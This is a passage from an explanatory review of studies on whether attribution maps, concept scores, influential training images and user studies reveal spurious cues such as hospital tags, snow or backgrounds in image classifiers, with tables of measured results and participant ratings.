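| Known-cue detection | $S(E_{spu}(x_{cue}),\, x_{gt})$ | The map picks out a cue that the user is looking for |
| Cause for concern | $S(E_{spu}(x_{clean}),\, E_{norm}(x_{clean}))$ | The map gives an unsuspecting user no reason to worry |
| False alarm | $S(E_{norm}(x_{cue}),\, E_{spu}(x_{cue}))$ | The map makes a normal model look spurious |

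The results for bone age were as follows.

| Measure and cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known-cue detection, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
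| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps highlight the tag fairly well when the image contains it. But to see this, the user has to open a tagged X-ray and ask for the map of the pre-puberty score, because the tag predicts that class. A map for another class, or for an untagged image, may not reveal the tag.

Known-cue detection is far lower for the blur, at 0.13 to 0.21. The blur covers the whole background, so even a correct map would not show a compact shape. An appendix to the longer version of the paper lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, under a different label and with no explanation of the difference. Adebayo and colleagues cite outside support for the main finding, a separate assessment by Zhou and colleagues (2021) in which attribution methods also failed on non-visible cues.

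Cause for concern simulates a user who doesn't know about the cue and has only clean images to inspect. It leaves out users who happen to open a tagged X-ray and notice the bright tag, a case other studies have tested with people. Guided Backprop's similarity score of 0.75 for the tag means the spurious model's maps look much like a normal model's. The other methods score 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so their maps did change when the model learned the tag.

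Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps don't indicate the presence of an unknown tag. That conclusion is reasonable for the engineer, who has only one model and no normal counterpart to compare it with. But the numbers alone don't establish it. Two normal networks that start from different random weights would also give somewhat different maps, and the measure has no baseline for that difference, so it is hard to tell whether 0.37 reflects the tag or ordinary variation between networks.

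The false alarms are more troubling. A variant of the measure compares a normal model's map with the ideal map that marks only the cue. For dog photographs with a tag, the gradient map's similarity to the ideal map was 0.76 for a normal model and 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag. SmoothGrad did little better, at 0.73 for the normal model and 0.76 for the spurious one. A user who looked for the tag on these maps would have found it about equally well in both models. The gap was wider for bone age, especially with Integrated Gradients (0.46 for the normal model and 0.67 for the spurious one), but a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model depends on it.

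Guided Backprop detects known cues best but also gives the most false alarms, probably because it tends to show any sharp-edged tag in its map, even one the model ignores. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that methods of this general type produce nearly the same map whatever the network's upper layers have learned.

False alarms could also arise with data other than images. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) sets up a similar test on several kinds of data, with the cue appearing only in the test set. The researchers put a bright pixel in the top-left corner of every test image from one class, or insert an irrelevant word such as "peach" into 95% of the test sentences from one class. The model could not have learned the cue in training, so an explanation that attributes its prediction to the pixel or the word may be misleading.

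### Scoring the concepts on the list

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues built on their concept vectors, lets the user ask about a concept directly instead of interpreting a bright patch. It comes closest to testing the model for the concepts on her list $R$.

The method works on one layer $l$ of the network. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations that image $x$ produces in that layer, and $h_{l,k}$ the function that turns those activations into a score for class $k$. If $v_C^l$ is the vector for concept $C$, scaled to length 1, the model's sensitivity to the concept on that image is

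$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

This is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the images in class $k$, a set written $X_k$, for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbb{1}\big[S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\big]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for an image with positive sensitivity and 0 otherwise. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9.

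Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector, so a single score could be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5, the value they expect from a concept unrelated to the class.

For bone age, Adebayo and colleagues chose six relevant concepts, the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects to judge a child's age: three rows of finger joints, the two forearm bones (radius and ulna) and the wrist. A board-certified radiologist marked these regions in the X-rays. The researchers used 325 images for each concept and fitted each vector 100 times. For the dogs, crowd workers supplied the concepts by answering questions about each breed, such as whether it has floppy ears.

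The researchers compared the concept scores of spurious and normal models with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. When they tested the planted cue as a concept, the scores revealed the model's reliance on the tag and on the stripes, but not on the blur. When they tested only the relevant concepts, six well-defined ones based on a radiologist's knowledge of the hand, the test could not separate spurious models from normal ones for any of the three cues.

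TCAV avoided the attribution maps' false alarms. When the researchers tested normal models for reliance on a cue, TCAV showed none. A user who suspects that a model relies on a tag can therefore trust TCAV more than a map, provided she can see the cue and collect examples of it.

The scores for relevant concepts barely moved, probably for two reasons. The first is that the task was designed so that the tag identifies only the pre-puberty class, and the network still has to tell the other four age groups apart by their bones. In the notation from the first section, $M$ contains the tag and much of $R$, so a test of $R$ correctly detects relevant concepts.

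The other reason is that the TCAV formula counts the images with positive sensitivity and ignores how large the sensitivity is. If learning the tag cut a network's sensitivity to the wrist to a twentieth of its former size on every image but left it above zero, the TCAV score for the wrist would still be 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for size. Such a measure might detect cases where a cue has weakened a relevant concept without displacing it.

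A failed significance test also doesn't prove that the two sets of scores are the same, and six concepts may be too few to detect a modest difference. But the comparison favored the method in one respect, because the researchers had normal models at hand. An engineer with a single model would have to decide from its scores alone whether, say, 0.8 for the wrist is suspiciously low.

### When relevant concepts do give something away

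An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that scores for relevant concepts can change when a network relies entirely on a cue instead. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. The caption always named the right class for one network and was wrong at different rates for the others. To find out what each network had learned, they tested it on pictures without captions, where a network that relies only on captions should fail.

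The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, however reliable the captions had been, but they sometimes used the caption to recognise cucumbers. As the captions became less reliable, accuracy on cucumbers without captions rose, and so did the TCAV score for the cucumber's appearance. The score for the relevant concept was therefore low when the networks relied on the caption. This is an example of the reverse difference, $R \setminus M$. A low score gives the user a reason to look for whatever the model uses instead, but she would still have to guess that it was the caption. The researchers tested captions as a concept because they had put them in the images.

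The same pattern holds for the biases that Kim and colleagues report in two widely used image classifiers. Using TCAV, they found that the concept "female" mattered for the class "apron", and that one racial group mattered for "ping-pong ball". They describe these results as confirming a suspicion, and earlier work had already linked ping-pong balls with race.

Testing relevant concepts can also reveal that a model uses the right feature for the wrong class. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. For level 1, the score was relatively high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. Her knowledge was enough to find this fault because her list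 of relevant concepts already included the aneurysms, but it would not have included a spurious cue such as a hospital tag.

### Ranking the training images

The third type of explanation that Adebayo and colleagues tested ranks the training images by their influence on the model's answer for a given test image, rather than showing features. It estimates influence from how much the error on the test image would change if a training image counted for more. A user who enters a tagged X-ray and gets back a page of tagged X-rays may conclude that the model relies on the tag. With spurious models, the share of tagged images among the top results did rise for tagged inputs. But as with the maps, the user has to pick a tagged X-ray first and then recognise what the results have in common.

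One popular check on such rankings proved misleading. It measures how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, on the theory that a good model should treat members of a class as alike. Spurious models did better on this check than normal ones, which makes sense because every tagged training image belonged to the same class. A network that groups images by tag therefore also groups them by class. An engineer who relied on the check could trust the faulty model more than a good one.

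Neither TCAV nor a ranking helps much unless someone proposes the cue. Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments. But Adebayo and colleagues found that segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Two hundred people rate the models

Similarity scores and significance tests are proxies for what people would notice, so the researchers also ran a user study with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Thirty described themselves as machine learning researchers, 21 as practitioners, and 52 as unfamiliar with the field.

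Participants assessed classifiers of dog breeds. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups and told only one group about the spurious cues that might be present. The others were blinded users. Participants judged normal and spurious models using SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images. In the control condition, they had only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The table shows the median ratings, with an asterisk for those the paper marks as statistically significant. The researchers compared each explanation's mean rating with the control's, so a rating can have an asterisk even when the medians are equal.

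| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, told of cues | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, told of cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

As Adebayo and colleagues stress, blinded participants did not conclusively reject spurious models with any of the methods, but the ratings were not a complete failure. Blinded participants who saw any explanation gave spurious models a 3, compared with a 4 from those who saw only predictions. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they also rated spurious models a point lower than normal ones. They apparently noticed that something was wrong, but not enough to rate the spurious models below the middle of the scale.

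A rating of 3 might stop a hospital from adopting a classifier if it requires a clear recommendation first, but would change nothing if the hospital goes ahead unless someone objects. The ratings also don't show whether the doubters had found the cue or merely disliked a noisy map. Influential training images lowered the rating of normal models to 3 as well, so doubt in that condition had nothing to do with whether the model was spurious.

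Only participants who were warned about the cues and saw TCAV scores gave spurious models a median rating of 2, effectively rejecting them. The warning didn't change the median for spurious models in any other condition. Warned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps stayed at 3, although the known-cue measure suggests that the maps marked visible cues well. If the maps also highlighted the tag in normal models, participants would have had little reason to be confident, but the study doesn't establish that this was why.

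The warning also lowered the median rating of normal models in the control condition from 4 to 3, while the rating of spurious models stayed at 4. Warned participants who saw only predictions were therefore more willing to recommend the faulty model than the good one. Predictions alone can't show which model depends on a cue, so the warning made these participants suspicious without helping them identify the faulty model.

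Something similar may have happened to the TCAV users. Those who knew about the cues gave spurious models a median rating of 2 instead of 3, but they also gave normal models a 3 instead of a 4. The gap was one point in both groups, so by that measure the warning made people stricter but no better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle the matter, and the lower rating is useful in practice because it means users reject the spurious model. Still, the result is a less clear success for informed users than the rating of 2 alone suggests.

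Because the study used dogs, participants didn't need special training to judge the cues. Nearly everyone knows that a hospital tag has nothing to do with being a beagle. The study therefore tests fairly directly whether people who know the category can use that knowledge to judge an unknown cue. It doesn't show how well radiologists would do with X-rays. They know the usual clutter in these images, but the category they have to check is far subtler.

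### Information that people cannot see

The poor results could mean that explanations of a spurious model contain no trace of an unknown cue, or that they contain one that people don't notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue for the second possibility in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They replace the human user with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The score is this classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

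Any two networks differ somewhat, so comparing just two models would run into the baseline problem described above. Cardozo and colleagues avoid this by training 100 spurious and 100 normal models for each cue, all from different starting weights. They train the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and test it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind, using images that were not used to train either the classifier or the models. To do well, the classifier has to find differences that hold across spurious models in general.

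The score has a basis in information theory. If the second classifier were ideal, its average error in bits, $\ell$, would be

$$\ell \simeq 1 - D_{JS}(X_{norm}, X_{spu})$$

where $X_{norm}$ and $X_{spu}$ are the distributions of explanations from normal and spurious models. $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers were rarely good enough for this approximation to hold, so the researchers settled on accuracy, which is also easier to interpret.

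The test used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, with three planted cues: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. The explanations were Integrated Gradients maps, influential training images, and concepts extracted from the network's activations. In the table, the first figure is the accuracy over all images. The figure in brackets is the accuracy over only the images that lacked the cue and came from a class that never had it in training.

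| Dataset and cue | Attribution maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 (0.59) | 0.89 (0.86) | 0.72 (0.58) |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 (0.69) | 0.88 (0.83) | 0.71 (0.60) |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 (0.61) | 0.80 (0.71) | 0.74 (0.65) |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.68 (0.62) | 0.60 (0.56) |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.87 (0.84) | 0.72 (0.64) |
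| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 (0.98) | 0.70 (0.65) | 0.57 (0.57) |

Every figure is above 0.5. The second classifier could identify a spurious model almost without error from the attribution maps for 3dshapes, even on images unrelated to the cue. Cardozo and colleagues say these maps contain no obvious signal that a person could use. They base this on their own inspection, not a user study, but it is consistent with the mild doubts of Adebayo's blinded participants.

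Extracted concepts did worst in most settings. On images without the cue, whatever their class, accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.65. This is the nearest equivalent to testing a tag-reliant model on clinical concepts, although the extraction method differs from TCAV. The result agrees fairly well with Adebayo's. A short list of concept values can carry little information about anything else, whereas a map has a value for every pixel.

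Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the three earlier measures because each type of explanation needs its own way of computing similarity, so a value for maps can't be compared with one for concepts. The measures also have no threshold at which an explanation counts as worthless. To demonstrate these problems, they made artificial attribution maps for a task with two shapes, hearts and ovals, and a planted stripe. One set of maps was ideal, with all the emphasis on the stripe or the shape as appropriate, and another was pure noise.

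| Artificial maps | Known-cue detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | Divergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Random noise | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

On the earlier measures, noise scores nearly as well as a perfect explanation at finding a known cue. The ideal maps also score 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure, which would normally count as a failure to alert the user. These results are a serious objection to using image similarity to evaluate explanations. The objection is weaker for the bone-age results, where values ranged from 0.13 to 0.81 and so were not all close to 1, and it doesn't apply to the user study.

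The divergence score also has a limitation, because its test does not fully match the word "unknown" in the paper's title. Nobody describes the cue to the second classifier, but it learns from the explanations of 140 models, labelled by whether they rely on that cue. Cardozo and colleagues attribute its success on 3dshapes to "sufficient prior knowledge". A more demanding test would train it on models that rely on a square or a stripe, then check whether it recognises models that rely on noise.

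It may also use differences that have little to do with whether a model relies on the cue. Spurious and normal models learn from different training images, which could cause differences throughout the network. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a spurious correlation can affect how a model processes unrelated classes, which would explain the high accuracy on images without the cue. These differences would be useful if they were similar across many cues, but scores computed separately for each cue can't establish that.

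The score measures how much information the engineer's explanations could contain, but it doesn't extract that information. To build the second classifier for her knee X-rays, she would need to train dozens of models that rely on the hospital tag, and she couldn't do that without first thinking of the tag.

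## Whether people notice a cue when an explanation shows it

The engineer would not need a second classifier if an explanation plainly marked the hospital tag and she realised the tag was unrelated to arthritis. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave people a similar task, and most succeeded. The paper introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction at a time. For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches, hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the changes in the classifier's output. It then displays the patches that contributed most to the label.

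### A classifier that detects snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs, picked so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. In the notation from the first section, $M$ contained snow and little or nothing from $R$.

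The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background, and the majority decided.

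| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes for such a small study, but students could spot the snow pattern without the explanations. Both mistakes fit it, and 12 students had already suggested it, among other guesses, from the predictions alone. The study also had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students may have worked out the pattern on a second look, or taken the repeated question about trust as a hint that something was wrong.

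The students who named the cue were also not always the ones who distrusted the classifier. Before seeing the explanations, 17 students did not trust the classifier but only 12 named snow, so at least five had doubts for some other reason, perhaps the two mistakes. Afterwards, 25 named snow and three still trusted the classifier, so at least one student did both.

In a larger study with text from the same paper, participants compared two classifiers that sort newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original messages, in which headers and authors' names give away the label. The other was trained on messages from which the researchers had removed many of these words. The first classifier scored 94.0% on test messages from the same collection but only 57.3% on religious and atheist web pages. The second scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so choosing by the usual test accuracy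 would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 100 online workers for each version of this experiment, all with basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. The workers saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side, for at most six messages and with six words per explanation, and picked the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. They were good at this both with LIME and with a cruder method that explains a prediction by removing the most influential words one at a time.

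*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) distinguishes this "model comparison" design from one in which people judge a single faulty model, as the students did with the wolves. Comparing models is easier because the workers only had to decide which list of words was more related to religion. The engineer has only one classifier, so she can't make such a comparison.

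### Clinicians and a model that predicts age

A much larger trial, published by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023, had worse results. It randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see a model's predictions with or without explanations. Each clinician read up to nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

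Clinicians saw the first two cases without AI advice, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. Six others came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. For 226 of the clinicians, the predictions came with heatmaps, which are attribution maps laid over the X-ray.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs that showed signs of age, such as low bone density. The table gives the change in the clinicians' accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

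| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about four points below their unaided accuracy.

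Jabbour told MDedge (*Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*) that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. MDedge also reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased based on patient demographics, and only 31.6% had used clinical decision support tools before. AuntMinnie reports 572 participants, which presumably includes people who dropped out before completing a case. Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers saw limited AI literacy as one possible obstacle and thought clinicians might need more training with the explanations.

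The cue was also harder to identify than snow, because a heatmap over the ribs doesn't show that the cue is age. Age is a real risk factor for pneumonia, so even a clinician who recognised the cue might not have dismissed it as quickly as they would a hospital tag.

Diagnostic accuracy is also only an indirect measure of whether clinicians noticed the cue. A clinician could find a heatmap odd and still let the score sway their diagnosis. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that showing clinicians a cue doesn't protect their decisions than that they fail to notice it.

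Other medical studies have found that explanations add little to a prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps were added, but the second increase was not significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. AI suggestions strongly influenced them, but adding explanations did not increase that influence. How useful the doctors said they found the explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions, so a user's report that an explanation helped is weak evidence that it did.

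### Backgrounds that repeat

Some newer methods try to show what the model detected in an image, as well as where, by displaying other images that activate the network similarly. If a model classifies a photograph of someone on railway tracks as dangerous, the explanation might be five more pictures of people on tracks. The user then has to work out what the pictures have in common.

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested how 33 people judge such explanations. They looked at 60 photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a decision that the scene was dangerous or not. Müller used no real model and assembled the explanations by hand to control what the five pictures in each one shared with the original photograph. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

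| What the five pictures shared with the original | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The person's action and relation to the tracks | 62.8 |
| The relation to the tracks, with varying actions | 54.8 |
| The relation to the tracks, with the same wrong action throughout | 56.6 |
| The action, with varying relations to the tracks | 39.9 |
| Only a surface feature, such as red clothing | 31.9 |

The last row is close to the case where a spurious cue has replaced everything relevant, and people marked it down heavily, but often without naming the cue. Participants also wrote a short label for what the AI had seen, and when clothing or another surface feature was the only link, only 41.9% of their labels mentioned it. Some wrote just "person" or "man". They could tell that the tracks were missing without knowing what the model was using instead. In the earlier notation, they noticed missing relevant concepts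 ($R \setminus M$) more reliably than spurious cues ($M \setminus R$).

*When more precision is worse*, a follow-up by Müller and Klausing (2026), tested an irrelevant feature that could appear alongside the relevant ones. Its 59 participants rated 128 combinations of photograph, decision and explanation. Three of the four features were relevant to danger, and the fourth was the background. Each feature matched the original photograph in either all five of the explanation's pictures or only two or three of them. A model that relies on the background would tend to find pictures with the same background, so a careful judge should prefer explanations with varied backgrounds.

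| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

The difference for the background was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one expected. When the distance to the tracks varied, participants gave significantly higher ratings if the background stayed the same, apparently because they gave the AI some credit for getting at least part of the scene right. When all three relevant features matched, the background made no difference.

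For 40 of the 59 participants, the ratings for repeated and varied backgrounds differed by less than five points. Fourteen preferred repetition and five preferred variation, so the average does not hide two large groups with opposite opinions. Everyone had been warned in an instruction video that overly similar concept images raise doubts about whether the AI will recognise other images.

Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have replaced the question of what the pictures revealed about the model with the easier question of which features matter for danger. They may then have ignored the background because it doesn't affect danger. If so, knowing the relevant concepts would make them less likely to notice the cue. In an earlier experiment by Müller, participants rated a system that only had to detect people. They knew it couldn't evaluate danger, but still gave it lower ratings when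 the people it missed were in danger.

The photographs may explain some of the indifference. They all came from one railway testing facility, where the backgrounds differed only in surface details. Even in the varied condition, two or three of the five pictures repeated the original background. Participants might have overlooked the pattern or attributed it to a small collection of photographs. Müller and Klausing consider the repetition easy to detect, and point out that a real explanation could be much subtler if every picture came from a rural area or a sunny day but no exact scene appeared twice.

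Written comments from the 2025 experiment support the idea that people simply like close matches. Participants explained nearly 2,000 ratings. Some complained that the pictures were too imprecise or too different from one another, but nobody complained that they matched the original too precisely. The participants in both experiments were novices, so railway safety staff or machine learning engineers might judge differently.

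### When the predictions are right

The railway ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the AI's decision. When Müller's participants agreed, they rated explanations based only on clothing or similar features 44.3 on average for "dangerous" decisions and 50.5 for "not dangerous" ones. When they disagreed, even closely matching explanations averaged only 40.7 and 33.1. Participants therefore rated correct decisions made for bad reasons above wrong decisions made for good ones. This is a reasonable way to answer a question about how well the AI did its job, but it makes spurious cues hard to catch, since they often lead to correct decisions.

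Before the study of 200 people described in the previous section, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) examined this more directly in a smaller study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. They also gave a reason, either from a list or in their own words.

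The model was normal in one of the five conditions. The other four each had a fault: reliance on a spurious background, mislabelled training images, top-layer weights that the researchers had reset, or breeds that the model had never learned. The table gives median ratings for three of the conditions.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
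| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The maps did show the problem. In a separate test with birds on sky and dogs in a bamboo forest, the three kinds of map had a similarity of 0.62 to 0.70 to an ideal map that marks only the background, while a map of random noise scored almost zero. Participants also noticed the problem. With each kind of map, most of those who judged the spurious model said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected.

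Yet participants' ratings of the spurious model varied widely, and some people still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants did not reject it as convincingly as the other faulty models. The medians for SmoothGrad don't show this difference, since the spurious and mislabelled models both had a median of 2. The difference is much clearer with Integrated Gradients, where the spurious model had a median of 3, the same as the normal model.

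Participants rejected the other faulty models mainly for their wrong predictions and seldom for their maps. With the spurious model, many had seen an odd map but had no wrong prediction to confirm their doubts. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of dogs may have encouraged participants to judge the models by their predictions, because they could check the breeds themselves. The engineer can't grade a knee X-ray at a glance, so she might pay more attention to the maps, or she might accept the classifier's answers.

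Professionals also look for faults where predictions are wrong. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine learning practitioners to help design a debugging tool. The tool combined SmoothGrad maps with lists of named concepts taken from crowd workers' descriptions of the maps. It also included an expert's notes on how to recognise each bird and a table of which species the model confused. The researchers then watched 18 practitioners each spend an hour using the tool to check a classifier of ten bird species, which was presented as the work of an intern who had left.

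The classifier had several planted faults. Every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training photograph did. Some test photographs of the woodpecker had no cactus, so this cue caused visible errors. Water identified the hooded merganser in both the training and test photographs, so the classifier could label the merganser correctly by relying on the water. Other faults involved relevant but incomplete concepts. For example, the classifier had learned to associate pine grosbeaks with red, although only the males are red and the females are yellow.

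Participants found an average of 3.5 faults with suitable corrections, and some experienced participants found as many as seven. But the researchers raised four specific failures with each participant after a period of free exploration, so participants didn't find all of them unaided. The average also excludes three experienced practitioners who found fewer than two faults and had little interest in examining the model's features.

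The practitioners started with the species that the model confused. Unless the researchers nudged them, they generally didn't consider that the model could depend on the wrong features even for a class with high accuracy. Some came across these features by accident when the tool displayed maps for correct predictions next to the errors they were investigating. Others opened the overall list of concepts and were surprised to find water or branches in it.

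Some participants also assumed that whatever the map highlighted in a correctly classified image must be relevant, and judged the features in misclassified images against it. Another participant decided from a few images that the model was biased towards colour, then looked only for confirmation instead of other faults. When the researchers warned people against assuming that correct predictions are based on relevant features, they reconsidered what might be wrong.

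If the test X-rays also carry a hospital tag, a practitioner who investigates only errors may never open the maps that show it. One of Balayn's participants, who worked with medical images, already knew that models can learn from irrelevant objects such as parts of a pacemaker, and wanted to search for those directly. The engineer could search for tags too if she had heard of the problem.

### Why the wolf study went better

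The studies differ in so many ways that a comparison can't isolate one cause. It does help to rule out a few simple explanations.

| Study | Participants | Where the cue appeared | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 27 graduate students | Snow in the highlighted patches | Say whether they trust the model and how it works | 25 named the cue, 3 trusted the model |
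| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | Heatmaps outside the lungs | Diagnose the patient | No significant benefit from heatmaps |
| Müller and Klausing | 59 novices | The same background in five pictures | Rate how well the AI did its job | No penalty for the background |
| Adebayo and colleagues | 54 people | Maps that emphasised the background | Decide whether to recommend the model | Median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 |
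| Balayn and colleagues | 18 practitioners | Maps and lists of concepts | Find and correct faults | Often missed cues behind correct predictions |

Snow is easy to see and name, unlike low bone density. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found a related limit on attribution maps. When the regions that distinguish the classes look much alike, even accurate maps stop giving people useful information. But being easy to name is not enough, because most participants were indifferent to railway backgrounds, which are as easy to name as snow.

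The wolf classifier also relied on snow instead of the animal, so its explanations left out almost everything a person would expect. That fits the railway results, where people penalised missing relevant features but not extra irrelevant ones. A classifier that uses both joint space and the tag could therefore be harder to catch than one that uses only the tag. The clinicians' results complicate this account, because a heatmap entirely outside the lungs also leaves out what a doctor would expect. However, the clinicians were diagnosing a patient and had not been asked to evaluate the model.

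A direct question about reliability probably helps, but people in Adebayo's 2020 study were asked one too, and some still recommended the faulty model. The students in the wolf study also had to explain how the classifier told the animals apart, which required them to propose a feature. Giving a rating or making a diagnosis doesn't require that. This may be why so many of the students named snow, though no study here compared the two kinds of question on the same explanations.

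Seeing more examples does not necessarily help people notice a cue. Railway participants saw hundreds of pictures and stayed indifferent, while the students needed only ten. Two of those ten were especially informative because the animal and the background suggested different classes. People can use such examples to test an idea about what the model uses, which they can't do with pictures in which the cue and the class agree.

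Lack of time does not explain the failures well either. Participants in Müller's 2025 experiment could study the pictures for as long as they liked, and many still didn't name the clothing. The clinicians answered a web survey, which gave them more opportunity to study a heatmap than a busy hospital ward would. None of these experiments varied the time available, so its effect remains unknown.

There is better evidence that trust in a system makes people follow its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

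| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions more often, but even they got fewer than half of those mammograms right, though they presumably knew the relevant concepts well enough to do better. Users could come to trust a classifier that relies on a hospital tag in the same way, after it correctly classifies a run of tagged X-rays. It could then fail when the tag is missing or misleading.

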